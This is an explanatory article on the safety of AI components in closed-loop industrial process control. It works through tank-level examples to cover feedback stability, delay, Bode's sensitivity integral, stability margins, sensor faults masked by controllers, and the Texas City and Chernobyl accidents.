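# The safety of AI in closed-loop industrial control

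## The control loop and where AI enters it

Industrial control is the automatic adjustment of valves, pumps, heaters and other equipment to keep a physical process in the condition its operators want. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) dates process control, the branch used in refineries and chemical plants, to about 1920. By then, large plants for ammonia and petroleum products had begun to run continuously, and the old practice of assigning one operator to each valve soon became impractical.

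Most of the controllers that took over from those operators follow short formulas. A newer component is artificial intelligence (AI), meaning models that derive their behaviour from data instead of from equations written by an engineer. Some AI models in plants only show predictions to staff. Others send commands to the equipment or change the targets that other controllers follow, and the results come back to the model as its next measurements. Engineers call this a closed loop.

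### One loop, four stages

Liquid flows into a tank from an upstream unit through one pipe and out through another, and a valve on the outlet sets how fast it leaves. The separator vessels on oil and gas wells have a loop of this kind. In the example in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026), a level controller moves the liquid outflow valve.

The plant is the physical process under control, here the tank with its liquid and pipework. Its state is the information about the present that, together with all later inflows and outflows, determines its future. The tank's state is a single number, the level. Larger plants need more numbers. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a reactor with a distillation column, using a model with 41 of them. The setpoint is the value at which the controller tries to hold the level, say 2 metres. The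 inflow is a disturbance because it affects the level and the controller cannot change it. The controller is the device or program that turns measurements into commands, and the actuator is the equipment that carries out those commands, here the outlet valve with its drive.

Each trip around the loop has four stages: sensing, prediction, decision and action. In the sensing stage, an instrument measures the level at 2.1 metres. The prediction stage estimates that, at the present inflow, the level will reach 2.6 metres in five minutes. The decision stage turns that estimate into a command, such as opening the valve wider, and in the action stage the valve moves. The level changes in response, and the instrument's next measurement includes that change.

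Other writers divide the loop differently. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists three functions, which are sensing, decision-making and intervention. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) lists perception, prediction, decision-making and action, plus adaptation. Prediction should be treated as a separate stage in a plant because an AI model can take it over without changing the other stages. Many simple controllers have no explicit prediction stage.

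### PID control, MPC and reinforcement learning

Suppose the tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, and liquid enters and leaves at 1 cubic metre a minute. The inflow then rises to 1.2 cubic metres a minute. If nobody adjusts the valve, the level climbs 10 centimetres a minute, from 2 metres to 3 metres in ten minutes.

The first automatic controllers were on–off devices, which made the process oscillate. In the 1920s industry turned to proportional action: the further the level is from its setpoint, the further the valve moves. With a gain of 0.5 cubic metres a minute for each metre of error, the outflow matches the new inflow once the level is 40 centimetres too high. There it stays. Operators at first removed this lasting offset by hand, by changing the controller's resting output, until manufacturers added an "automatic reset". That device, now known as integral action, accumulates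 the error over time. Its contribution keeps changing while any error remains, so the loop can settle only where the error is zero. Derivative action, a third term, responds to how fast the error changes. Together the three make the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller:

$$u(t) = u_0 + K\left[\,e(t) + \frac{1}{T_I}\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + T_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}\right]$$

Here *u* is the command (the outflow), *u*₀ its resting value and *e* the error, which for an outlet valve is the measured level minus the setpoint. An engineer tunes the gain *K* and the times *T_I* and *T_D*. The first and last terms in the bracket add up to roughly what the error would be after a time *T_D* if the present trend continued, so derivative action is a crude forecast. Process engineers rarely use derivative action, according to Skogestad's review, and the usual loop in a process plant therefore responds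 only to present and past errors.

The PID formula is linear. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), most controllers in the chemical industry are PID controllers because plants mostly run near a steady state, where a linear approximation is often good enough, and because PID is easy to implement. PID works much less well for strongly nonlinear processes with no steady state in the desired range.

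*Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes PID and model predictive control (MPC) as arguably the most popular feedback strategies in chemical processes. MPC uses a mathematical model to predict the plant's behaviour over a fixed time window and searches for the sequence of commands that best meets an objective within stated limits. It applies only the first command, then takes a new measurement and optimises again.

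Reinforcement learning (RL) uses trial and reward, usually in a simulator, to train a policy, which is a rule that maps the available information to a command. The reward can combine cost, distance from the setpoint and safety. Once trained, the policy computes each command directly from the latest measurements.

### Open loop, advisory mode and closed loop

A controller works in open loop if it does not use the measured results of its commands to choose later ones. One example is a timer that opens the outlet valve at fixed hours. Another is feedforward control, which here means measuring only the inflow and setting the outflow to match. If the flow meter reads 1% low, the tank gains 10 litres a minute, which raises the level by 30 centimetres in an hour. Feedback from the level would correct this error, but the feedforward scheme has none.

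In advisory mode, the AI recommends a command and a person decides whether to apply it. In closed-loop mode, commands reach the plant without a person entering them, and the measured results shape the next commands. The distinction is less firm than these definitions suggest, because advisory mode also has a loop, which passes through the operator, and its protection depends entirely on the operator's judgement. If the operator accepts every recommendation, the system operates as a closed loop, but more slowly.

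Official guidance treats the move from AI that advises to AI that issues commands as a large step. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, covers AI in the computer systems that run physical equipment. For passive systems, which only make recommendations, it suggests that engineers put those recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. For active systems, which issue commands, it urges caution because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and it advises owners to limit active control without a human in the loop.

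Older technology went through the same progression. IT/OT Insider's *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI* traces it for advanced process control, the industry's name for MPC and related methods. In the 1970s, engineers only read the output of simulations that took hours to run. From the mid-1980s, software made live recommendations, which most operators at first overrode. In the 1990s, it began controlling a few variables within narrow limits, and after 2000 it ran around the clock, with operators able to override it. The article places most industrial AI at the read-only step, with some starting to make recommendations. A vendor of industrial AI sponsored the article, which cites no survey, so this assessment is an informed impression at best.

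### The layers of a plant

Several layers of controllers run a plant, and each layer sets the targets for the one below it. Operators supervise the controllers with the help of alarms. If the plant crosses a safety limit, a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) uses its own sensors, logic and valves to bring it to a safe state.

| Layer | Task | Rough pace | What AI can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
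| Field instruments | Measure levels, flows, pressures and temperatures; move valves | Seconds or less | Soft sensor |
| Basic control | Hold each measured quantity at its setpoint, mostly with PID | Seconds to minutes | Direct controller, or tuning of the existing one |
| Supervisory control and optimisation | Choose the setpoints for basic control | Minutes to hours | Forecaster, setpoint optimiser |
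| Alarms and operators | Diagnose faults, start standby equipment, change the operating plan | Minutes | Supervising agent |
| SIS | Stop or isolate equipment at a limit | Seconds, and only on demand | Nothing that makes the safety decision |

A rule of thumb, more than any fixed standard, determines how fast each layer runs. Skogestad recommends that each control layer respond 4 to 10 times more slowly than the one below. A simple loop completes 63% of a change within one time constant and 98.2% within four, so at a ratio of 4 the lower layer has nearly finished responding before the upper one changes its setpoint. At ratios of 3 or less, the layers start to interfere with each other and resonate. For example, if a flow loop has a time constant of 10 seconds, the level loop above it should have one of 40 to 100 seconds, a supervisory controller about 3 to 17 minutes, and an optimiser 11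 minutes to nearly 3 hours. A learned model added to this stack must keep the same spacing, however quickly it can compute.

### What AI can replace

The least intrusive addition is a soft sensor, a calculation that infers a quantity from other measurements. It is useful where an instrument would be slow, costly or unreliable. Soft sensors are older than modern AI, and Skogestad includes simple ones among the 18 standard elements that the process industry was using by the 1960s. With machine learning, the calculation can be a model trained on plant records. For the tank, a soft sensor could estimate the level by adding up inflow minus outflow. But the 1% meter error described above would make the estimate drift by the same 30 centimetres an hour unless a real level reading corrected it from time to time.

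In *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, Neve supports this use with the example of the Texas City refinery explosion of March 2005, in which a distillation tower overfilled with hydrocarbons and 15 workers died. He writes that a model tracking the material flowing in and out could have exposed the gap between the level indicators and the tower's real contents. This is plausible because the material balance is elementary physics, but it is a judgement made in hindsight, not a test. It also assumes that somebody would have acted on the discrepancy.

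In the prediction stage, a forecaster might estimate the inflow for the next hour, or a product purity that the laboratory will not report until the evening. MPC already uses its process model as a forecaster, and a learned model can replace it. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) notes that control performance can suffer if the model represents the process poorly.

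Setpoint optimisers, one step further along, output a target such as "hold the level at 1.8 metres", and the PID controller below still moves the valve. This limits some kinds of damage, because the fast loop keeps rejecting disturbances whatever target it receives, but the PID controller will track a bad setpoint as closely as a good one. According to Skogestad, industrial plants usually have no separate optimisation layer, and people do the economic optimisation by hand or engineers build it into the control layer. An AI optimiser may therefore replace an operator's habits rather than another program.

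Replacing the PID controller is the most drastic change, because the model's output then goes straight to the valve. The case for it is weakest on ordinary loops. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025), a comparison of PID, MPC and learned controllers, describes PID as performing well with only three parameters and simple tuning, and recommends learned controllers only for problems that are hard to model. RL can also be used without replacing the PID controller. Devarakonda and colleagues review a line of work in which RL adjusts the PID settings and the PID formula still computes the control output.

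A supervising agent does part of the operator's work, such as starting the standby pump when a duty pump fails or deciding whether to cut throughput when a heat exchanger deteriorates. Neither basic control nor the SIS makes these decisions. Vyas and Mercangöz give the task to agents built on large language models (LLMs) in a simulated plant with eight basic control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. The agents issue operator-level commands from a layer above the basic control system, and the design does not let them bypass the protective logic.

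Advice on using AI in the SIS comes close to prohibiting it. CISA says LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Neve goes further and wants shutdowns, interlocks and PID loops to stay deterministic because modern AI is probabilistic. That reason is not quite right, since a trained network with fixed weights can return the same output for the same input every time, just as a PID controller does. The real difficulty is that nobody can tell from the weights how the network will respond to an untested input.

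AI can fill any of these roles, but in most plants classical methods still do. MPC is common in refining and petrochemicals. Skogestad reports from his own experience that most other process industries still rely mainly on combinations of PID controllers and simple logic for advanced control. These combinations can do more than their reputation suggests. In Skogestad's separator study, one pressure controller holds 70 bar by adjusting a compressor. If the compressor reaches full speed, a second controller with a setpoint of 71 bar begins to close the feed valve, and a selector that passes on the lowest of several commands keeps the well's pressure above 170 bar. The scheme needs no online process model. Skogestad reports good results in simulation but concedes that the stability theory of such switching schemes is unfinished. AI is usually added above or beside structures like this one, so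 its safety depends on how it interacts with them. Evidence from robots, vehicles and power grids applies to process plants only where the same mechanism is at work.

### Why a wrong output in a loop is different

Suppose a model recommends an outflow of 1.2 cubic metres a minute from a tank whose inflow is 1. If the recommendation only appears on a screen, an operator may discard it, in which case the level stays at 2 metres and the error doesn't affect the model's next input. In a closed loop, the valve opens automatically and the level falls 10 centimetres a minute. Five minutes later the model receives a correct reading of 1.5 metres, which its own error produced.

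A sound controller would respond to the low level by closing the valve, which would correct the mistake. But the low level may be outside the conditions in the model's training data, a mismatch known as distribution shift, and the next output can then be worse than the first. Measuring accuracy on recorded plant data cannot show which will happen, because the model's outputs do not affect the next recorded measurement. RL partly avoids this problem because its policies are trained on the results of their own commands, though those results usually come from a simulator.

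## How feedback corrects errors and how it amplifies them

A closed loop can remove an error or enlarge it, depending on how strongly and how late it responds. According to Åström's *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020), feedback weakens disturbances and makes good systems from bad components, but it can also cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the plant. Nyquist's stability criterion, published in 1932, and Bode's 1945 book provide the mathematics for telling these cases apart. Their results apply to a neural network as well as to a PID formula, provided engineers know how the network responds to small changes in its input.

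### The sensitivity function

Engineers usually treat a disturbance as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies and work out what the loop does to each. The loop gain *L* is the factor that multiplies a wave on one trip through the controller, valve, plant and instrument. It is a complex number because the trip can change both the wave's height and its timing. By convention, *L* leaves out the minus sign of the correction, so the loop pushes against the wave when *L* is positive and with it when *L* is negative.

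Suppose a wave would move the tank's level by *d* with the controller off, and moves it by *y* with the controller on. The loop adds a response of −*Ly*, so

$$y = d - Ly \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = \frac{d}{1+L} = S\,d, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1+L}.$$

If *L* is 9, the sensitivity function *S* is 0.1 and the loop removes 90% of the disturbance. If *L* is 0, the loop has no effect. If *L* is −0.8, each trip around the loop returns 80% of the wave with the same sign, and the contributions 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … add up to an *S* of 5. *S* rises to 20 when *L* is −0.95 and is infinite when *L* is −1. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) describes the size of *S* as the reciprocal of the distance between *L* and −1. A loop therefore enlarges every wave for which *L* is less than 1 away from −1.

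*S* also determines how much an error in the plant model matters. At a frequency where *L* = 9, a plant that responds 10% more strongly than its model changes the response to a setpoint by about 1%, so feedback can make an accurate system from inaccurate components. If *L* = −0.8 at another frequency, the same 10% error moves *L* to −0.88 and raises *S* from 5 to 8.3, so the loop is much more sensitive to model error there.

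### A tank with a delay

*L* usually becomes negative because of delay. Delaying a sine wave by half a period turns it upside down, so a correction that arrives half a period late reinforces the error it was meant to oppose. A tank already contributes a quarter of a period of delay, because its level peaks that long after the inflow does.

Take the tank with a floor area of 2 square metres and let the controller act once a minute. Let *x(k)* be the level error at minute *k*. The controller sets the outflow so that the level changes by *K* times the measured error over the next minute, but the measurement is *d* minutes old (*d* now stands for the delay):

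$$x(k+1) = x(k) - K\,x(k-d)$$

The error dies out if and only if

$$0 < K < 2\cos\!\left(\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}\right).$$

In *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, Matsunaga (1999) credits this result to Levin and May (1976) and Kuruklis (1994). The limit can be derived by assuming that the error is multiplied by a complex number λ at every step, which gives λ^(d+1) − λ^d + K = 0. The error shrinks if every root λ has a size below 1, and neither shrinks nor grows if the largest roots have a size of exactly 1. Setting λ = e^(iω) and comparing angles on both sides gives ω = π/(2d+1) for the oscillation that appears first as *K* rises. Comparing sizes gives K = 2 sin(ω/2), which equals the cosine expression above.

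The gain must stay below 2 with no delay, 1 with a one-minute delay, 0.618 with two minutes and 0.445 with three. At those limits, the level oscillates with periods of 2, 6, 10 and 14 minutes.

Suppose *K* = 0.8 and a surge raises the level by 10 centimetres at minute 0. With no delay, the error falls to 2 centimetres after one minute and 0.4 after two. With a one-minute delay, the controller first acts on a reading from before the surge, so the error is still 10 centimetres at minute 1. It then acts on the reading from minute 0 and removes 8 centimetres, leaving an error of 2 at minute 2. But the latest available reading, from minute 1, is still 10, so the controller removes another 8 and the level is 6 centimetres too low at minute 3.

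| Minute | Error with a one-minute delay (cm) | Error with a two-minute delay (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | −6.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | −7.6 | −6.0 |
| 5 | −2.8 | −14.0 |
| 6 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
| 7 | 5.5 | −10.8 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 | −1.5 | 12.9 |
| 10 | −3.8 | 21.5 |

With the one-minute delay, the swings shrink by about 11% a minute and the level settles. With a two-minute delay, they grow by about 8% a minute, and the error reaches −32 centimetres at minute 15. The controller, the tank and the accuracy of the readings are the same in both columns.

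The loop that settles still performs poorly. At a period of six minutes, its *L* is exactly −0.8, so a disturbance that would make an uncontrolled level swing by 1 centimetre makes this one swing by 5 centimetres. The same loop cuts a four-hour swing to about 3% of its size, so an operator who looks only at daily trends would think it excellent.

A controller with a lower gain can remain stable with longer delays. The proportional controller described earlier, with 0.5 cubic metres a minute for each metre of error, corresponds to *K* = 0.25. If it acts once a minute, it is stable with a delay of five minutes but unstable with a delay of six.

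### Bode's integral

It would be convenient to tune a controller until *S* was small at every frequency. For most loops Bode proved this impossible:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_j \mathrm{Re}(p_j)$$

Here ω is the frequency, and each *p* is an unstable pole, whose real part is the growth rate of a part of the loop that would diverge on its own. The formula requires a linear loop with fixed settings that is stable when closed, and *L* must fall faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. If no part is unstable by itself, the right side is zero. Any reduction of *S* on a logarithmic scale at some frequencies then requires an equal total increase at others. For example, cutting disturbances to a tenth over one band could require a 26% increase over a band ten times as wide. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

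The condition on *L* matters because some textbook loops avoid the trade-off. After the chapter *Frequency Domain Analysis*, Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback gives an example of a simple first-order process under proportional control in which feedback reduces disturbances at every frequency. Emami-Naeini and de Roover analyze another loop that reduces disturbances more than it amplifies them, and they relate the difference to how much faster the loop becomes when closed. The tank with *K* = 0.25, acting continuously and without delay, is also an exception. But if its valve and instrument together respond with a lag of four minutes, the integral is zero. The loop still cuts a four-hour swing to about a tenth, but it enlarges swings with a period of about 21 minutes by 47%. Chen, in *Principles of Feedback Design*, notes that the gain of practical mechanical systems usually falls at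 least as fast as 1/ω, and generally faster, so the exceptions are of limited use.

In *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) treats the integral as a conservation law. He calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and likens a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Stein argues that the designer can't spread the dirt thinly over all higher frequencies, because the loop would have to respond very precisely at those frequencies. Sensors, computers, actuators and the plant itself all become unpredictable beyond some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, so all the dirt has to fit below it.

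A neural network is not linear, so the theorem does not cover it in general. But close to a steady state, a smooth network with fixed weights responds almost in proportion to small changes, so the trade-off applies to it as to any other controller. The trade-off may be easy to miss in training. If an RL reward mostly reflects slow deviations and the simulator rarely produces faster ones, training does little to prevent the network from amplifying the faster ones.

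### Unstable plants

Some plants diverge without control. In a reactor whose reaction releases heat, for example, a rise in temperature can speed up the reaction and release more heat. For such plants, the right side of Bode's integral is positive, so total amplification must exceed total reduction. Stein points out that unstable dynamics inside the controller also add to the right side.

The size of the penalty depends on the ratio of the growth rate, *p*, to the available bandwidth, Ω. If a designer spreads the amplification evenly, the smallest achievable *S* is exp(π*p*/Ω). Stein's example is the X-29, a research aeroplane with forward-swept wings. Its unstable mode grew at a rate of 6 per second, and its structure and computers limited the bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. That gives a factor of 1.6 before any performance is required of the controller. Requiring good performance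 up to 3 radians per second raises it to about 1.75. The best phase margin (a measure of tolerance to extra lag, explained below) was then 35 degrees, below the military requirement of 45. Several design teams looked for a better controller and found none, and the aeroplane flew under a special exemption.

Stein, who did part of the design work through his employer Honeywell, says the teams noticed the problem late because their automated design tools had hidden it. The same could happen with a learned controller, because training returns the best policy it finds even if no acceptable policy exists. A calculation with Bode's integral takes minutes and can show before training that no policy will be acceptable.

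His rule of thumb for aircraft is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. The mechanism is the same in a reactor, so if a temperature error there grows by a factor of 2.7 in ten minutes, the sensors, valves and model should remain reliable for oscillations with periods as short as about six minutes. Delay makes control harder still. According to Åström and Murray's textbook, the product of growth rate and delay should stay below about 0.3 if the unstable part and the delay are to add no more than 90 degrees of phase lag between them. For this reactor, that means a total delay of less than about three minutes.

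An unstable plant also needs continuous control. The tank's level stays where it is if its controller freezes while inflow and outflow match, whereas any small temperature error in the reactor starts to grow once its controller freezes. Switching off a misbehaving AI controller therefore works only if another controller takes over at once or the plant can reach a safe state in time.

### Four outcomes

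"Unstable" is a common description of almost any loop that behaves badly, but it covers four different outcomes, and they call for different remedies.

| Outcome | Condition | Effect of halving the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded offset | The loop is stable, a disturbance persists, and nothing in the controller accumulates the error | The offset halves |
| Amplified noise | The loop is stable, and the noise contains frequencies that the loop enlarges | The resulting movement halves |
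| Sustained oscillation | Small errors grow, but the loop responds less strongly in proportion as the swings get larger | The final swing stays the same |
| Runaway | Errors grow, and nothing in the loop stops them before the plant reaches a physical limit | Growth from a small error takes longer; an unstable plant may recover if the error stays within its control range |

The offset is the mildest of these. Under proportional control it equals the change in inflow divided by the gain, so raising the gain from 0.5 to 2 would cut the tank's offset from 40 centimetres to 10. But a gain of 2 corresponds to *K* = 1, which is the stability limit for a one-minute delay. Integral action removes the offset without such a high gain, although it adds some lag. If the sensor is biased, integral action brings the reading to the setpoint but leaves the true level wrong.

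Noise reaches the plant because the controller cannot distinguish a random measurement error from a real change. Suppose the level instrument has independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. At *K* = 0.8 and no delay, the controller turns them into real level movements of 0.8 centimetres. With a one-minute delay, the movements grow to 1.6 centimetres, which is larger than the measurement errors. Reducing *K* to 0.2 with the same delay brings them down to 0.4 centimetres. The loop is stable in all three cases, so a stability test would not reveal the difference.

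A perfectly linear loop oscillates at constant amplitude only if its gain is exactly at the limit. Oscillations that last for weeks in a real plant therefore usually involve something nonlinear, unless a periodic disturbance is driving them. *Frequency Domain Analysis* gives the approximate condition for such an oscillation as *L* × *N(a)* = −1, where *N(a)* is the effective gain of the nonlinear part for swings of size *a*. An on–off controller meets this condition easily because it moves the valve fully for even a small error, so its effective gain is high for small swings and low for large ones. Small swings grow and large ones shrink until the loop settles into an oscillation in between. A valve with limited travel has a similar effect. If the tank's outflow can change by at most 1 cubic metre a minute in either direction, the growing swings in the two-minute column level off at about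 95 centimetres either way. A tank only 2.5 metres high would overflow.

Runaway is different because the plant itself makes the error grow. Suppose a reactor heats up by 0.1 °C a minute for each degree it is above its target temperature, and full cooling removes 1 °C a minute. Full cooling can still lower the temperature when the reactor is 8 degrees above target, but at 12 degrees the reaction adds 1.2 °C a minute and no controller can recover. Stein states more generally that a loop around an unstable plant is stable only locally, because every actuator has limits.

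Stein applies this to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Below about 700 megawatts of thermal power, the reactor was open-loop unstable, because more steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. Operating rules prohibited sustained running below that level, but the crew was holding the reactor at about 200 megawatts with automatic power control that was barely stable. When a test cut the steam to a turbine, the steam fraction rose and the controller inserted the available rods at full speed. The rods had too little effect and moved too slowly, and the power rose to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rating. The operators had earlier disabled automatic shutdown circuits that, in Stein's view, would have saved the plant. He calls this his own, very simplified reading of the accident, so it is better taken as an illustration of local stability than as a full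 explanation. It still shows that a controller can make an unstable plant appear steady until very little room is left for correction.

### Stability margins

Margins measure how much a loop can change before it becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which *L* can grow. The phase margin is the extra lag, as an angle, that the loop tolerates at the frequency where *L* has a size of 1. The delay margin is the same tolerance expressed as time. The stability margin is the shortest distance between *L* and −1, and it equals the reciprocal of the largest size of *S*. Åström and Murray give reasonable values as 2 to 5 for the gain margin, 30 to 60 degrees for the phase margin and 0.5 to 0.8 for the stability margin.

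The tank with *K* = 0.8 and a one-minute delay misses all three ranges. Its gain margin is 1.25, its phase margin 19 degrees and its stability margin 0.18. Halving *K* to 0.4 raises these to 2.5, 55 degrees and 0.55, all within the usual ranges, but weakens the response to slow disturbances.

One good margin does not guarantee the others. *Frequency Domain Analysis* includes a loop with an apparently generous gain margin of 266 and phase margin of 70 degrees. Its stability margin is only 0.27, and it oscillates heavily after every setpoint change because *L* passes close to −1 at a narrow resonance. Process engineers often use a simpler check, the Bode stability criterion, which requires *L* to be smaller than 1 in size at the frequency where its lag reaches 180 degrees. According to teaching material from UC Santa Barbara, the criterion works for loops with delays, but only if there is a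 single such frequency and the open loop is stable apart from at most one integrator. A learned component that responds strongly in a narrow range of frequencies can break the single-frequency condition.

An AI component can use up a loop's stability margin by adding delay, even if it is accurate in the usual sense. In the one-minute tank at *K* = 0.8, the loop no longer settles if a soft sensor or learned controller makes each command arrive 34 seconds later. Yet during a 10-centimetre swing lasting four hours, a reading that is 34 seconds old is wrong by at most 1.5 millimetres, so the delay would barely show up in an accuracy test on plant records. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) models the computation time of AI components as part of the loop for this reason. Computation time matters most for language models that reason at length before they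 answer.

A trained network can also destabilise a loop by responding too steeply near the setpoint, even if it closely matches a stable rule. Suppose the rule is to remove 0.8 times the error, and the network instead removes 0.8*x* + 0.5 sin *x* centimetres for an error of *x* centimetres. The network never differs from the rule by more than half a centimetre, and the differences average out to zero over a wide range of levels. But its slope at the setpoint is 1.3, above the limit of 1 for a one-minute delay. An error of half a centimetre therefore grows into a lasting swing of about 2.4 centimetres either side of the setpoint, repeating every six minutes. A network with a slope of 0.7 everywhere would differ more from the rule on average, but would make the loop more stable.

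A designer can guard against steep responses by limiting the largest ratio of output to input that any component can produce. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if each component is stable by itself and the product of their largest ratios around the loop is below 1, even if the components are nonlinear. For example, a plant that amplifies signals at most twofold forms a stable loop with a controller whose ratio never exceeds 0.4. The theorem doesn't account for timing, so many loops that would work well fail its condition. It gives no guarantee for the tank, because a constant surplus of inflow raises the level without limit, which makes the ratio infinite.

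## Sensing: wrong measurements inside a loop

A controller adjusts a tank's level using only the instrument's reading. If the instrument is wrong, the controller moves the real level until the reading matches the setpoint.

### Five kinds of measurement error

The effect of a measurement error on a loop depends on how the error behaves over time. Noise is random and averages out to zero. A bias is a constant error, and a drift is a bias that grows slowly, such as when deposits build up on a probe. A frozen reading repeats an old value. A state-dependent error changes with the condition of the plant. Learned sensors are prone to this last type because their training data cover some conditions better than others.

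| Error | Effect in a closed loop | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The controller turns part of it into real movement | Scatter in the reading |
| Bias | The true value shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction | A brief disturbance when the fault begins |
| Drift | The true value creeps away from the setpoint | Usually nothing in the reading itself |
| Frozen reading | Correction stops, and integral action may drive the valve to its limit | A reading with no scatter at all |
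| State-dependent error | The loop gain changes | Disagreement with other measurements under certain conditions |

A frozen reading can do damage quickly. Suppose the tank's inflow and outflow match and the reading freezes at 1.95 metres, 5 centimetres below the setpoint. The controller has a gain of 0.5 cubic metres a minute per metre and an integral time of 10 minutes. It keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove and keeps closing the valve, so the true level rises by half a metre in 20 minutes and by 1.5 metres in 40. If the reading freezes exactly at the setpoint, the valve stays where it is, and any later change in inflow makes the level rise or fall uncorrected.

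State-dependent errors can destabilise a loop, just as an overly steep network can. Suppose a soft sensor is correct at 2 metres but reports a change of 13 centimetres for every real change of 10 centimetres. This multiplies the loop gain by 1.3, which is enough to destabilise the tank with a one-minute delay at *K* = 0.8. If the soft sensor's output moves in the opposite direction to the level, the controller pushes the level further from the setpoint.

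### How a loop hides a biased sensor

Suppose the level is steady at 2 metres when the instrument starts to read 0.5 metres low. The display drops to 1.5 metres, so the controller partly closes the outlet. Liquid accumulates until the display is back at 2 metres, when the true level is 2.5 metres. With the proportional gain of 0.5 alone, the display is within a centimetre of the setpoint after 16 minutes. By then the outflow again equals the inflow, so the flow meters look normal too. A tank 2.5 metres high would be full, and a high-level alarm on the same instrument would not sound.

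This is called fault masking. Without a controller, the display would have stayed at 1.5 metres, and an operator would probably have asked why. A controller with integral action always masks the fault as long as the loop is stable and the valve has travel left. In this tank, a proportional controller also masks it at the usual inflow, because the level is steady only when inflow equals outflow.

A slow drift does not cause the initial dip. If the error grows to 0.5 metres over 30 days, the display stays practically at the setpoint throughout. The tank gains 1 cubic metre of liquid while 43,200 cubic metres pass through it, a surplus of 0.0023%, which is far too small for ordinary flow meters to detect. Tests of language-model agents as plant supervisors have included a drifting sensor on a kiln and biased sensors in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant.

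### The Texas City level transmitter

The Texas City explosion shows how far a level reading can be from the actual level. An operator had closed the tower's outlet valve, so no automatic controller masked the fault. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), reconstructs the level during the start-up. The tower was 52 metres tall, but its level transmitter covered only 1.5 metres near the bottom.

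| Time on 23 March 2005 | Transmitter reading | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% (2.4 m) | 48 m |

The explosion followed at 13:20. The transmitter measured the level from the buoyancy of a body hanging in the liquid. Once the body is fully submerged, more liquid adds no buoyancy, so the reading stops rising. Buoyancy also depends on the liquid's density. Investigators found the transmitter set for a specific gravity of 0.8, but the liquid in the tower had a specific gravity of about 0.67 when cold and 0.55 at the temperature it reached in the base. At 0.55, the transmitter reads 78% when the body is fully submerged. The reading therefore fell as the furnace heated the liquid, even though the tower was still filling. The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was used for a different process.

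The falling reading matched what the operator expected, because the level usually dropped during start-up. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded at about 78%, but its worn parts had jammed. According to the CSB, the operator took the alarm's silence as confirmation that the level really had dropped.

The start-up procedure called for an automatic controller with a setpoint of 50%. Every reading in the table is higher than that, so the controller would have opened the outlet valve and probably prevented the overflow. But operators typically ran the tower well above 50%. With a setpoint of 95%, all four readings would have been below the setpoint, and the controller would have kept the valve closed.

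### Keeping the plant near the training data

A learned sensor's output may also be unreliable outside a certain range. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, derive a condition under which a controller keeps the plant inside that range. Their main application is a vehicle that estimates its position from camera images. They assume that the plant's dynamics are linear and known, and that only the relation between image and position has to be learned.

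The argument combines two bounds. The first concerns the sensor. Its error is at most *R*₀ at the training points, and within a radius *r* of them it grows by at most *S* for each unit of distance. At a distance ρ from the training data, the error *e* therefore satisfies

$$|e| \le R_0 + S\rho.$$

The second bound concerns the loop. Let *D* be the distance the plant would stray from the training data with perfect measurements, and let *G* be the largest factor by which the loop turns measurement error into movement. Then

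$$\rho \le D + G|e|.$$

Each bound depends on the other: the sensor is accurate only if the plant stays close to the training data, and the plant stays close only if the sensor is accurate. Substituting the first into the second gives

$$\rho \le \frac{D + GR_0}{1-GS}, \qquad |e| \le \frac{R_0 + SD}{1-GS},$$

and the plant remains within the radius *r* if

$$G \le \frac{1 - D/r}{S + R_0/r}.$$

The paper prints the numerator of the error bound as *R*₀ + *D*, but its derivation gives *R*₀ + *SD*. The printed bound is too low if *S* is greater than 1.

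Suppose a soft sensor for the tank has *R*₀ = 2 centimetres, *S* = 0.2 and *r* = 50 centimetres, and that *D* is 10 centimetres. The guarantee then requires *G* to be at most 3.3. With a one-minute delay and *K* = 0.4, *G* is about 1.3, so the guarantee holds. The level stays within 17 centimetres of the training data, and the soft sensor's error stays below 5.5 centimetres. With *K* = 0.8, *G* is about 6 and the guarantee no longer holds, although the loop is stable with an accurate sensor.

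Fault masking makes *G* at least 1, because a controller that holds the reading at the setpoint shifts the actual level by the full amount of any constant sensor error. With the figures above, no tuning of such a controller can satisfy the condition if *S* exceeds 0.76. The remedy is then a better sensor or more training data.

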